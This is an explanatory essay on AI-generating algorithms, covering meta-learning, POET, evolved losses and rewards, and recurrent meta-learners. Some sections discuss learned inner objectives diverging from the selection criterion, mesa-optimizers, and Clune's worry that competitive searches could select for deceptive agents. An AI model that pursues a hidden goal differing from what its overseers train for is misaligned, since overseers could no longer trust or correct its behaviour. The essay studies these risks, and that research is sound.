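# Nested optimization loops in AI-generating algorithms and the goals of the learners they produce

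## What an AI-generating algorithm is and where goals sit in its loops

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is an algorithm that produces learners. It tries out many designs for a learning system, lets each one learn something, scores the outcome, and uses the scores to decide which designs to try next. The name comes from the computer scientist Jeff Clune, whose paper *AI-GAs* (2019) proposed that such a search could one day produce general artificial intelligence, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter, and that people would need to design very little of it by hand.

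Such an algorithm has at least two nested loops. The slow outer loop changes the learners' designs and selects among them by some score, the outer criterion. In the much faster inner loop, each learner practises on its own tasks. The learner may also optimize something, its inner objective, which can differ from the outer criterion. Natural evolution, which Clune takes as his model, selects organisms by how well they survive and reproduce, yet the brains it produced learn within a lifetime from signals such as pain and pleasure. Whether artificial learners will likewise come to pursue something other than the score used to select them depends a good deal on where in the loops an objective enters, and on who or what puts it there.

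Clune contrasts his proposal with what he calls the manual approach, which he thinks nearly all AI researchers follow. They invent building blocks one at a time, such as attention mechanisms, memory modules and ways of exploring (his own partial table lists dozens), and someone will eventually have to combine them into one machine. He suspects that this would take an effort like the Apollo programme. He expects a search to do better mainly because of what happened in computer vision, where researchers spent years designing feature detectors by hand until, from about 2012, networks that learned their own features overtook them. He expects the same to happen to the machinery of machine learning itself. He also points out that evolution has already produced general intelligence once, so the approach can work in principle. That tells us little about how long it would take, since evolution had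 a planet's worth of computation. Clune leans towards AI-GAs producing general AI before the manual approach does, but says that his uncertainty is high.

### The three pillars

Clune divides the work into three "pillars": searching for a neural network's architecture, searching for its learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which it learns.

An architecture specifies which operations a network applies to its input and in what order. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used a program to find one for recognizing images. The program kept a population of 100 small networks. In each cycle it drew 25 of them at random, chose the most accurate as a parent, and copied its architecture, usually with one random change to an operation or a connection. It then trained the child for 25 passes through the training pictures,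 scored it on 5,000 held-out pictures, added it to the population and discarded the oldest member. One experiment went through 20,000 networks in about seven days on 450 graphics processors. The best design, enlarged and retrained, set a record at the time on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with 83.9% of its first guesses correct. People wrote the objectives of both loops, which differ slightly in that training lowers each network's error on the training pictures, while the search raises accuracy on the held-out pictures.

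Work on learning algorithms falls, in Clune's account, into two families. One keeps a familiar learning rule and searches for a network that the rule can teach quickly. Its best-known member is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, by Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Suppose the aim is a network that can recognize a new kind of object after one or a few pictures of it. MAML draws a batch of such tasks. For each task it starts from the same weights θ (the adjustable numbers in the network) and takes one or a few steps of gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error L:

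θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

where α is the size of the step. MAML then measures L again at the adapted weights θ′, on fresh examples from the same task, adds up the results over the batch, and shifts the original θ so that this sum falls. The starting weights therefore count as good only if they do well after learning.

The other family trains a recurrent network, which carries its activity forward from one step to the next. After training, the network's weights stay fixed and it learns through changes in that activity. RL², from 2016, is an early example in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and receives rewards.

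Clune considers the environments pillar the least studied and probably the hardest. Systems that play against themselves already produce their own training material, but no amount of self-play at Go will teach a machine to write poetry, because the board and the rules never change. Clune thinks generating lessons towards a chosen skill is useful when the learner already has most of what the skill requires, but he doubts it would work for general intelligence. A score for intelligence gives no guidance at the start, and he borrows an example from the evolutionary search researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who pointed out that nobody could breed intelligent life by giving bacteria IQ tests. He prefers an open-ended process that keeps inventing challenges and solving them, in the hope that general intelligence emerges as the solution to one of them.

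### POET

Clune's main example of such a process is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, which he built with colleagues at Uber. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* on a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network controls the walker's hips and knees, and the walker has to cross an obstacle course of gaps, stumps, stairs or rough ground. A short list of numbers describes each course. At each step the walker earns 130 times the distance it moves forward, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its motors. It loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

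A run begins with one flat course and one walker whose weights are random. POET then repeats the following operations.

1. It makes new courses. At set intervals it looks for courses whose walker scores 200 or more and produces up to 512 altered copies of them, with a wider gap, say, or a higher stump. Each copy inherits a clone of its parent's walker. POET throws out every copy on which that clone scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It ranks the rest by how much they differ from present and past courses, lets walkers from elsewhere try them, and admits a few. At most 20 courses stay active, and the oldest make way for the newest.
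2. It trains every walker on its own course. The method is evolution strategies, which creates 512 slightly perturbed copies of the weights, runs them all, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well.
3. It attempts transfers. Every so often POET tries each walker on all the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. A visitor that beats the resident takes its place.

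Transfers were essential for solving the hardest courses. When Wang and colleagues switched them off, POET solved no courses in their hardest class. In one run with transfers, the walker on flat ground had settled into a shuffle on its knees, which was good enough there. At iteration 400, POET copied this walker to a new course with small stumps, where over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it kept improving and reached a score of 349. The kneeling walker reached 309 with the same amount of training. In each full run, POET made nearly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker in this way, and about half succeeded.

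They also trained new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had solved. On one course with wide gaps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9. The walkers had learned to go up to an obstacle and stop, since a walker that stands still cannot fall. Crossing the gap would have earned far more, so the fault lay in the search rather than the reward.

POET implements only part of an AI-GA. People chose the walker's body, network and learning method, and *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, reports that the original demonstration still had trouble balancing creativity against optimization. People also wrote the reward, which is the limitation that matters most for the question of goals. Clune's full proposal requires the search to also generate the reward function, which defines success in an environment, so no person would specify what the agents are trained to do. Wang and colleagues call a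 separate reward for each environment a natural extension and leave it to future work.

Someone would still have to define what makes an environment worth keeping, and Clune admits he has no answer. The idea he finds most promising is to favour environments where agents trained in earlier environments learn faster than untrained agents, and where they make progress, so that the task is neither trivial nor hopeless. Both conditions concern how well the agents learn and don't limit which goals they learn.

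### What each level scores, and how often it changes

In a complete AI-GA, an outer search produces a learning rule, and the learning rule trains an agent. Ordinary machine learning has the same levels, except that people supply the rule. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft et al., 2018) describes a system that keeps the levels unusually distinct.

A reinforcement-learning agent follows a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, and the total reward it collects is its return. Improving the policy requires a loss function, a formula that turns the agent's experience into a number that training tries to lower. People normally write this formula. Houthooft and colleagues used an outer loop to find it, representing the loss as a small network that takes the agent's recent history as input. The outer loop creates many variants of this network by perturbing its parameters and sends them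 to separate workers. Each worker draws a random task and trains a policy from random weights, updating it at regular intervals to lower the loss it was given. The worker then runs the trained policy three times and reports the average return. The outer loop changes the loss only after this training ends, moving it towards the variants whose policies ended with high returns, so each revision of the loss requires many complete training runs.

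The agent learns by minimizing the loss, and evolution evaluates the loss by the agent's final return. In most of the experiments, the evolved loss does not take the reward as an input. It does so only where the agent could not otherwise infer the task. Houthooft and colleagues had to help the search at the beginning by mixing in a conventional hand-written loss, whose share they gradually reduced to zero.

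The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives a general definition with two levels of optimization. The inner level minimizes a task loss on a task's training data, starting from shared knowledge φ. The outer level adjusts φ to minimize the adapted learner's meta-loss on each task's test data, averaged over a distribution of tasks. The two losses can be the same function, as in MAML, but the definition does not require it.

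| Method | What the outer loop changes | What the outer loop scores | What the learner changes | What guides the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | The wiring, once per trained child network | Accuracy on held-out pictures | Weights, throughout training | A written training loss |
| MAML | Starting weights, once per batch of tasks | The task loss after adaptation, on new examples | Weights, in one or a few steps per task | The same written loss |
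| Evolved Policy Gradients | The loss function, once per round of full trainings | Return of the finished policy | Policy weights, every so many steps | The evolved loss |
| Recurrent meta-learning | All weights, between lifetimes | Performance over many tasks | Activations, at every moment | Nothing that anyone wrote down |
| POET | The courses, at set intervals | Suitable difficulty and novelty | Walker weights, at every iteration | A written walking reward |

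Several of these outer loops are not evolutionary. MAML's is ordinary gradient descent, and recurrent meta-learners usually use gradients too. Clune stresses that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach" and that the outer optimizer could be an evolutionary algorithm, a gradient method or perhaps Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the score and uses it to choose the next trial. He stressed this partly because many researchers had dismissed evolutionary methods and he did not want them to dismiss AI-GAs too, but there is also evidence that the outer optimizer can be exchanged. When Real and colleagues reran their architecture search with a reinforcement-learning controller proposing the designs, evolution was ahead early on and found networks that needed less computation to run, but the accuracies were similar by the end. The discussion of inner objectives below therefore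 does not assume that the outer loop resembles natural selection, although how the loop works may still affect which objectives it tends to produce.

### Three sources of an inner objective

Sometimes the experimenter writes the inner objective. In MAML, a person supplies the loss for each task, the learner reduces that loss, and the outer loop evaluates the starting weights by the same loss on new examples. Because both loops use the same loss, their objectives can't diverge. The loss may still not capture what the experimenter wanted, but that can happen in any machine-learning system.

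In other systems the outer loop searches for an explicit objective, as in Evolved Policy Gradients. The evolved loss is a stand-in for the return that works well on the tasks that shaped it, but an agent that trains on it later will lower the loss whether or not the return goes up. Houthooft and colleagues found that their loss could still teach agents some tasks outside the range it had evolved on, though *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the method as effective for only a small family of tasks at a time. A mismatch between loss and return is manageable because the objective exists as a separate object, so one can compute the loss for any behaviour and compare it with the reward to find where they conflict. The survey also covers later work that evolves losses as symbolic formulas, which people can interpret directly.

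Finally, an objective can arise inside a network's weights and activations without being written in its program. A recurrent network that learns by its activity alone must have some internal way of telling better from worse, or at least must behave as if it had. This source leaves the most room for a mismatch with the outer criterion, because the outer loop scores only behaviour, and only on the tasks it presents. Two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour on all of those tasks earn the same score, so selection cannot favour the one that matches the outer criterion. They may still lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this mismatch the centre of its argument about mesa-optimizers, which are learned systems that themselves search for whatever scores high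 on an objective represented inside them.

The sources can also be layered. A written loss determines how the learning rule changes a network's weights, but not what the trained network pursues, if it pursues anything. POET's walkers train on a written reward, but they have only two hidden layers of 40 units each and no memory, so they are probably too simple for the question to arise. A far larger agent trained on the same kind of reward over thousands of generated worlds might well have aims of its own that nobody wrote, and a successful AI-GA would produce such agents.

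### What Clune says about values

Values are a main concern in the safety section of Clune's essay. He thinks an AI produced by an AI-GA is less likely to share human values than one people build piece by piece, because the people running the search have less control over the result. They would probably also understand it less, though he concedes that current networks are already so hard to interpret that the difference may not matter much.

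Clune worries more specifically about competition. The settings that make an AI-GA most likely to succeed may also give its products dangerous values. A researcher might try to speed up progress by copying the side of nature that is "red in tooth and claw", with agents fighting for survival in a simulated world. If violence, deception or cunning helps agents win there, the search will select for them. This could happen by accident, when someone sets up incentives without seeing what they reward, and Clune notes that AI systems routinely surprise researchers with the strategies they find. People might also take the risk knowingly, because an organization that believed competition was faster would have a reason to use it despite the danger.

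Clune argues here by analogy with life on Earth and reports no experiment. The danger he describes also differs from the mismatch that unwritten objectives allow. In his competitive world, deception helps learners survive, so the outer loop selects for it. A better choice of criterion and environment would address that, but it would do less about a learner that scores well under a benign criterion while pursuing a different goal.

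Clune also warns that a researcher might combine the right ingredients with enough computation and get a sudden, unexpected jump in ability, although he thinks signs of progress would more likely come first. Another risk is that the simulated agents might suffer, as enormous numbers of animals did during the evolution of human intelligence. He calls for safety research specific to AI-GAs and wants the people who build them to do some of it. In long discussions, people whose judgement he respected told him to keep the idea quiet. He published it because he reasoned that someone will take this path if it is the fastest one to general AI, and that society is better off knowing the risks beforehand.

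## Evolved learners and evolved rewards, 1987 to 2010

Researchers have simulated an evolutionary outer loop around a learning inner loop since the 1980s, long before Clune named such systems. By the early 1990s, some of the simulated learners inherited their own goals. By 2009, researchers had a formal way to ask which goal a learner should have to score well on a given criterion, and they often found that this goal differed from the criterion itself. They were interested in animals or good engineering, and they mostly considered the difference useful.

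### The Baldwin effect

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could steer evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Suppose survival depends on a difficult skill. Animals that learn it live to reproduce. Among their descendants, those born with part of the skill learn the rest sooner and leave more offspring. Through this process, called the Baldwin effect, a skill that every individual once had to learn can become innate over many generations.

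In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated this effect with a simulation they call extreme and unrealistic. Each organism is a neural network with 20 potential connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ possible wirings (about a million) gives any advantage. The genome has one gene per connection, which can be 1 (present), 0 (absent) or ? (set by learning). On each learning trial, the organism sets all its ? connections at random. If this produces the right wiring, the organism keeps it.

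*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) explains that every organism gets 1,000 trials to find the right wiring, and its fitness falls with the number it needs. Fitness is highest for an organism born with the right wiring and lowest for one that never finds it. The outer loop is a genetic algorithm that gives fitter organisms more offspring and mixes the parents' genomes.

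A little arithmetic explains why learning helps. An organism with k question marks and no wrong gene finds the right wiring on any one trial with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so its chance of finding it within a lifetime is

P = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰

With ten question marks, P is about 62%. With five, the organism needs only 32 trials on average. A genome that is half right therefore gains some fitness, and each further correct gene adds more. Without learning, a genome with 19 of its 20 genes correct is no fitter than one with none correct. Houghton's (2024) commentary *Cooperation as well as learning* describes the benefit of learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

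Evolution with learning found the right wiring after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, whereas evolution without learning never found it. Even if evolution without learning had found it by chance, it would probably have lost it again, because mating with an ordinary partner breaks up the set of 20 genes. According to Hinton and Nowlan, an organism with the right genes leaves on average fewer than one equally good offspring without learning, and more than one with it. They also noticed little pressure to replace the last few question marks, because an organism can almost always set a few switches correctly in a handful of random trials. They limit their claim to problems that evolution would find hard to search unaided, so the Baldwin effect matters little if small genetic changes in nature usually lead to steady gains in fitness.

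The learner in this model has no goal of its own. It guesses at random until the program signals, without error, that it has succeeded. The same test ends its search and determines its fitness, so the criterion for learning can't differ from the criterion for selection. Hinton and Nowlan point out in a footnote that a real organism would need some ability to recognize success, and that this ability would have to evolve before the Baldwin effect could begin. They add that some traits that are now innate may once have been behavioural goals of an animal's ancestors.

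### Goals that agents inherit

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, left it to evolution to supply the ability to recognize success. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. An agent senses what is near it and moves one square at a time. Its genome encodes two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a number for how good its situation is, and its weights never change during the agent's life. The action network chooses the moves. The agent inherits only the starting weights of this second network, which then change through learning. At each step t, the agent compares its present evaluation E with the previous one:

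r = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

where x is what it senses. If r is positive, learning makes the last move more likely in that sort of situation. If r is negative, learning makes it less likely.

Agents in this world reproduce if they gather enough energy and die if they starve or meet a carnivore. Nobody wrote a fitness formula. In the terms used earlier, the outer criterion is survival and reproduction, the evaluation network holds the inner objective, and only selection connects the two. An agent whose evaluation network rated carnivores highly would learn to approach them and would probably have few descendants.

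Ackley and Littman compared populations that had both evolution and learning with populations that had only one. The combination was best at keeping a population alive to the end of the simulation. Mitchell and Forrest report that learning alone did almost as well and evolution alone did far worse. The original paper reports no statistical tests and omits the learning rates and many other details. For this reason, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world and published the code for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran each variant 4,000 times and stopped a run if its population was still alive after 2,000 steps.

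| Agents with neural networks | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed weights) | 905 |
| Evolution only | 837 |
| For comparison: random walk | 864 |

The original three variants kept their order, but evolution helped little. Evolution alone did worse than a random walk. Agents in the learning-only populations inherit nothing from their parents, so comparing them with agents that had both evolution and learning shows that evolved goals and instincts together added only about 60 steps. Replacing the neural networks with a short list of adjustable rules, while keeping both, added about 200. However, a run of 2,000 steps gives selection little time to work, and the most interesting original results came from much longer runs.

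Ackley and Littman let one well-adapted population run far past the original time limit. Mitchell and Forrest report that, among the genes concerned with food, those for valuing being near it hardly varied between agents in early generations, while those for the action network's starting weights varied a good deal. The low variation suggests that selection was removing mutants, so agents apparently needed the goal at this stage to learn to eat. In later generations, agents inherited a tendency to walk towards food, which selection preserved, and the genes for valuing food began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect.

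Ackley and Littman also described a harmful effect, which they called shielding. Once the inherited behaviour is good enough, a faulty evaluation does its owner little harm, so selection does little to correct it. They attributed the population's long survival to the Baldwin effect and its eventual extinction to shielding. An inner objective can therefore drift away from the outer criterion without bringing any advantage, because selection acts on behaviour and the behaviour no longer depends on the objective. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one population, and Mitchell and Forrest cautioned in 1993 that nobody had fully analysed the reversal in the food genes or measured its strength. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave the question to future work because the effects appeared over more than three million steps.

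A poorly chosen goal can also do damage immediately. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to mate, and rewarded them according to their energy. The agents learned to lose interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution, even though energy seems a sensible proxy for fitness. The researchers fixed this by adding a separate reward for the act of mating, which they compare to pleasure or orgasm. With it, learning kept populations alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction. The added reward was another proxy for fitness. They did not reward agents for their number of descendants, which would be known much too late for an agent to learn from it.

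### The optimal reward problem

Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given and studies how an agent can collect more of it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward evolution should give an animal. They distinguished reward, the signal an agent learns from moment to moment, from fitness, a score for its whole life, though the field often treats the two as one. They point out that an animal's reward always comes from its own brain, for example through the dopamine system, and evolution determined what triggers it.

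Their definition starts from a particular learning agent A, a set R of reward functions that A could use, and a distribution of environments. If A lives in an environment E with reward function r, the result is a history h of everything that happened. A fitness function F turns this history into a number. The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)]

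The average 𝔼 is over the environments A might be born into and chance events during its life. The definition does not require r* to resemble F. r* also depends on A, so two agents that learn differently may need different rewards to do well by the same measure of fitness.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that needs food and water. It lives on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. One corner has food and another has water. These corners are chosen at random for each life and stay the same for all 75,000 steps. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. After it drinks, its thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not directly increase it.

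The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action a in state s. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the next actions b. α is the learning rate, and γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally takes a random one.

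In the outer loop, Singh and colleagues exhaustively tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. For each function, they tried a range of learning and exploration rates and kept the best result. The best reward function was as follows:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

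The top row matters most because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. When the agent is hungry, its reward is 0.04 lower per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst isn't counted in fitness. Many reward functions outperformed the best one based only on hunger, and all of these penalized thirst. Results depended heavily on the size of the penalty and were best at 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it ate less because not being thirsty was so rewarding in itself.

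The most literal translation of fitness into reward, a positive number when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because it included no negative rewards. The agent's estimates of each action's value all start near zero, so a small penalty makes any action it has tried look worse than those it has not, which drives it to explore.

The thirst penalty probably helps by shortening the delay before drinking affects reward. If only food is rewarded, drinking leads to reward only after the agent has crossed the grid and eaten. Each Q-learning update passes information about that reward back by one step, so the agent may have to make the journey many times before it learns the value of drinking. With a thirst penalty, drinking improves the reward immediately. The outer search can build the need for water into the reward because that need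 is the same in every environment, but the agent has to learn the water's location, which changes from life to life. Given unlimited time, Q-learning would also find the best behaviour for a reward based on food alone, but an agent that lives for 75,000 steps does better with the thirst penalty.

Singh and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to curiosity and play, which evolution probably made enjoyable because they contributed to reproductive success. They note that Ackley and Littman came close to their approach, but evolved what Singh and colleagues call a secondary reward, a judgement of how promising a situation is. A reinforcement learner normally learns this judgement from the primary reward.

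### Why a limited learner benefits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, replaced evolution with a human designer and argued that the advantage of a different reward comes from the agent's limits. Write J(R) for the score that an agent with certain fixed limits achieves, by the designer's own measure, when it pursues the reward R. If the designer may choose any R from a set that includes the designer's own objective R₀, then

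max J(R) ≥ J(R₀)

because R₀ is always available as a choice. The inequality is strict whenever pursuing R₀ does not lead the agent to the best behaviour that some other reward in the set would have produced. For a limited agent this happens easily.

Their first example is a bird looking for worms on a grid of three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one of the corridors. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants as many worms eaten as possible. The bird learns a model of the grid and plans d steps ahead, and the most distant worm is eight steps away. If the worm is further off than the bird can plan, every action looks equally worthless and the bird wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore let the reward include a second term:

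R = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term pays it for doing what it has not done lately, which turns aimless wandering into a systematic search.

They looked for the best pair of weights at each planning depth. At depth 0 the reward made no difference, since a bird that does not plan acts at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 and above, the plain worm reward was optimal. At depths in between, the mixed reward helped a lot, and in some cases a bird using it did as well as one that planned two steps further ahead with the plain reward.

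Sorg and colleagues then gave the bird unlimited planning but let it see the worm only when standing on it, with no memory of which corridors it had already checked. Rewarded only for worms, this bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps. A bird moving at random ate about 1,200 in the same time, so careful planning with a wrong model of the world can be worse than no planning. With the best mixed reward the bird ate about 14,900, roughly two thirds as many as an agent that kept track of the unchecked places. Although the designer cared only about worms, that reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and worms a weight of 0.147.

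Such a reward cannot help an agent without limits. Sorg and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, but it follows almost directly from their definition. An unlimited agent can carry out any rule for turning its past experience into actions. If its reward is the designer's objective, it will choose the rule that scores highest by that objective, so no other reward can lead it to a better one.

These results mean that a mismatch between inner objective and outer criterion is not always an accident. In the drift that Ackley and Littman observed, selection had merely stopped correcting the goals. In the thirst and worm experiments, the search selected rewards that differed from the criterion because those rewards led to higher scores on it. A more thorough search would not remove this difference and would probably find such rewards more reliably. A related idea appears in the 2019 argument about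 mesa-optimizers, that a proxy can reduce the computation a learner needs.

A reward chosen in this way suits a particular learner in particular surroundings. If the reward compensates for a weakness, it can become a handicap when the weakness disappears. For example, if the bird's eyesight later improved enough to see where the worm was, it would still be rewarded mostly for novelty.

### How far this carries beyond small worlds

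The condition for a benefit is easy to meet. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) observes that in practice all reinforcement-learning agents are limited, whether in computation, in what they can represent or in how much data they get. We can't tell from this how large the benefit will be. In the planning experiment it was greatest for birds of middling ability and vanished for the best planners, so we can't assume that it grows with the learner's ability. But a planner that is unlimited on a grid of nine squares would be badly limited in almost any other environment.

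It is less clear that a search would find these rewards in a larger world. Trying all 3,240 candidates is possible when a reward consists of four numbers, but, as the 2018 paper notes, exhaustive search does not scale. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presented a method that gradually improves the reward using the agent's own experience, and later work in deep learning has learned whole loss functions. People also helped the early searches by deciding that the reward could depend on thirst or on how recently the bird had done something. Sorg and colleagues chose their features to make up for the agent's limits. A search that also had to discover features such as thirst would be much harder, and the narrow range of penalties that worked suggests it could easily fail.

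The thirst and novelty rewards were also harmless in the worlds for which the researchers selected them. The researchers chose them because they produced more of what the designer wanted. Harm could come only from a later change in the agent or its surroundings, or from a selection criterion that was wrong to begin with.

The biggest difference between these agents and modern networks is that the agents had a built-in component for specifying a goal. Ackley and Littman gave theirs an evaluation network, Singh and colleagues used a reward function, and the outer loop only had to find the contents of that component. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a network without such a component will form an objective at all. If it does, the reasoning about limits should still apply, since selection would favour whatever objective works best for that learner, whether or not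 it matches the score.

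## Recurrent networks that learn without weight changes, 2016 to 2023

In 2016, two research groups trained neural networks that had no component for holding a goal and no hand-written learning rule. The outer loop was ordinary reinforcement learning across many different tasks. After training, the weights stayed fixed, but the networks could learn a new task, sometimes from a single try.

### How RL² produces a learner

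A recurrent network's activity carries over from one step to the next, so it can serve as a memory. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained such a network on tasks drawn at random from a large family, such as mazes with different layouts.

1. The program draws a task and clears the network's memory.
2. At every step the network receives the state of the world, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It then chooses its next action.
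3. When an episode ends, the world returns to a starting state but the network keeps its memory. The task stays the same for n episodes, which together make up one trial.
4. After the trial, the program clears the memory and draws another task.

The outer loop adjusts the weights w to increase the expected reward over the whole trial:

J(w) = 𝔼[Σ γᵗrₜ]

where the sum runs over every step of all n episodes, γ discounts later rewards as before, and the average 𝔼 is over tasks and chance events. Because the sum covers the whole trial, a network can gain by spending the first episode of a maze searching for the target if this lets it go straight there in the second. If the outer loop counted each episode separately, it would give no credit for information that pays off only in a later one.

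This produces a learning procedure without anyone specifying one. On a two-armed slot machine whose better arm changes at random from task to task, a network that always pulls the left arm does no better on average than one that pulls at random. If a small change in the weights makes the network slightly more likely to repeat an action after a reward, its average score goes up, so the outer loop reinforces the change. As long as the tasks call for different behaviour, the network can do well only by using what it has seen so far to work out which task it is in.

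Duan and colleagues tested the method on slot machines of this kind, which researchers call bandits. Each arm paid 1 or 0, and its probability of paying 1 was fixed, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They compared the network with several hand-designed strategies, including the Gittins index strategy, which scores each arm on its record so far and pulls the highest-scoring arm.

| Average total reward | Random pulls | Gittins index | RL² |
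|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The Gittins index is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count less, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it, so slightly better strategies are possible in short games. In the largest game, the network did clearly worse than the Gittins strategy. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate that strategy, and it performed equally well. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

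In the maze experiment, the network received its surroundings only as images, along with its last action, its last reward and the end-of-episode flag. It earned 1 point for reaching a red target, and lost 0.04 points per step and a little more for hitting walls. It trained on small mazes, with two episodes in each. In new mazes of the same size, successful runs took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. In larger mazes, a size not used in training, they took 180 and then 152. These figures are from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs. Even the best network sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched for it again.

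### A learned rule that differs from the one that trained it

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind developed nearly the same method in parallel. They were more interested in families of tasks with a common structure that a network could exploit.

One bandit task had eleven arms and allowed five pulls per game. Nine of the first ten arms gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 5, and the position of this good arm changed from game to game. The eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the amount showed which arm was the good one (0.2 meant arm 2, for example). The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then pulled the good arm four times. The first pull earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a pull of one of the other arms, but the whole game earns 20.55 on average. Trying the other arms one by one until the good one turns up earns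 about 11.

In another bandit task, the reward probabilities changed during each game, quickly in some games and slowly in others. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning formula to the network's choices and found that its effective learning rate was higher when the probabilities changed quickly, an adjustment no one had programmed. The outer loop's separate learning rate governed weight changes and was not used in the test games.

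They also borrowed the two-step task from neuroscience. Each round starts with a choice between two actions. The first leads to room X with probability 0.75 and otherwise to room Y. The second usually leads to Y. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the network has to learn which is which in each new episode. Suppose it takes the first action, ends up in Y instead of X, and is rewarded. Neuroscientists expect a "model-free" learner, which keeps a running value for each action, to repeat the first action because a reward followed it. A "model-based" learner, which uses knowledge of where actions lead, would switch to the second action because it is more likely to lead to Y.

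The trained network switched, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because the odds of reaching each room never changed, so training could have built the right response to each combination of room and reward into the weights. Wang and colleagues point out that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation suitably, and they suspect that their network worked this way. The experiment still shows that the inner learning rule can behave quite differently from the outer one.

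### What the memory must keep track of

A two-armed bandit is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose that each arm has a fixed chance of paying, and that before the first pull every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After w wins and l losses, the estimated chance that an arm pays on the next pull is

(w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

The table follows a short game.

| | Arm A, wins and losses | Estimate for A | Arm B, wins and losses | Estimate for B |
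|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| Pull A, win | 1, 0 | 2/3 | 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| Pull A, lose | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| Pull B, win | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1, 0 | 2/3 |

After the second pull both estimates are 1/2, but the arms are not equally worth trying. Suppose two pulls remain. Pulling B first earns 1/2 on average. If B wins, its estimate rises to 2/3 and the player should stay with it. If it loses, the player should go back to A, at 1/2. The expected total is

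1/2 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 ≈ 1.08

The same calculation for pulling A first gives 1.05, because A already has a record and one more result would change its estimate less. With only one pull left, both options are equally good.

A player must therefore remember four counts and, in a game of fixed length, how many pulls remain. The order of the results doesn't matter. Estimates alone are not enough, because an untested arm and an arm with one win and one loss have the same estimate. A network with fixed weights has to hold all this information in its activity, and it must learn to do this during training.

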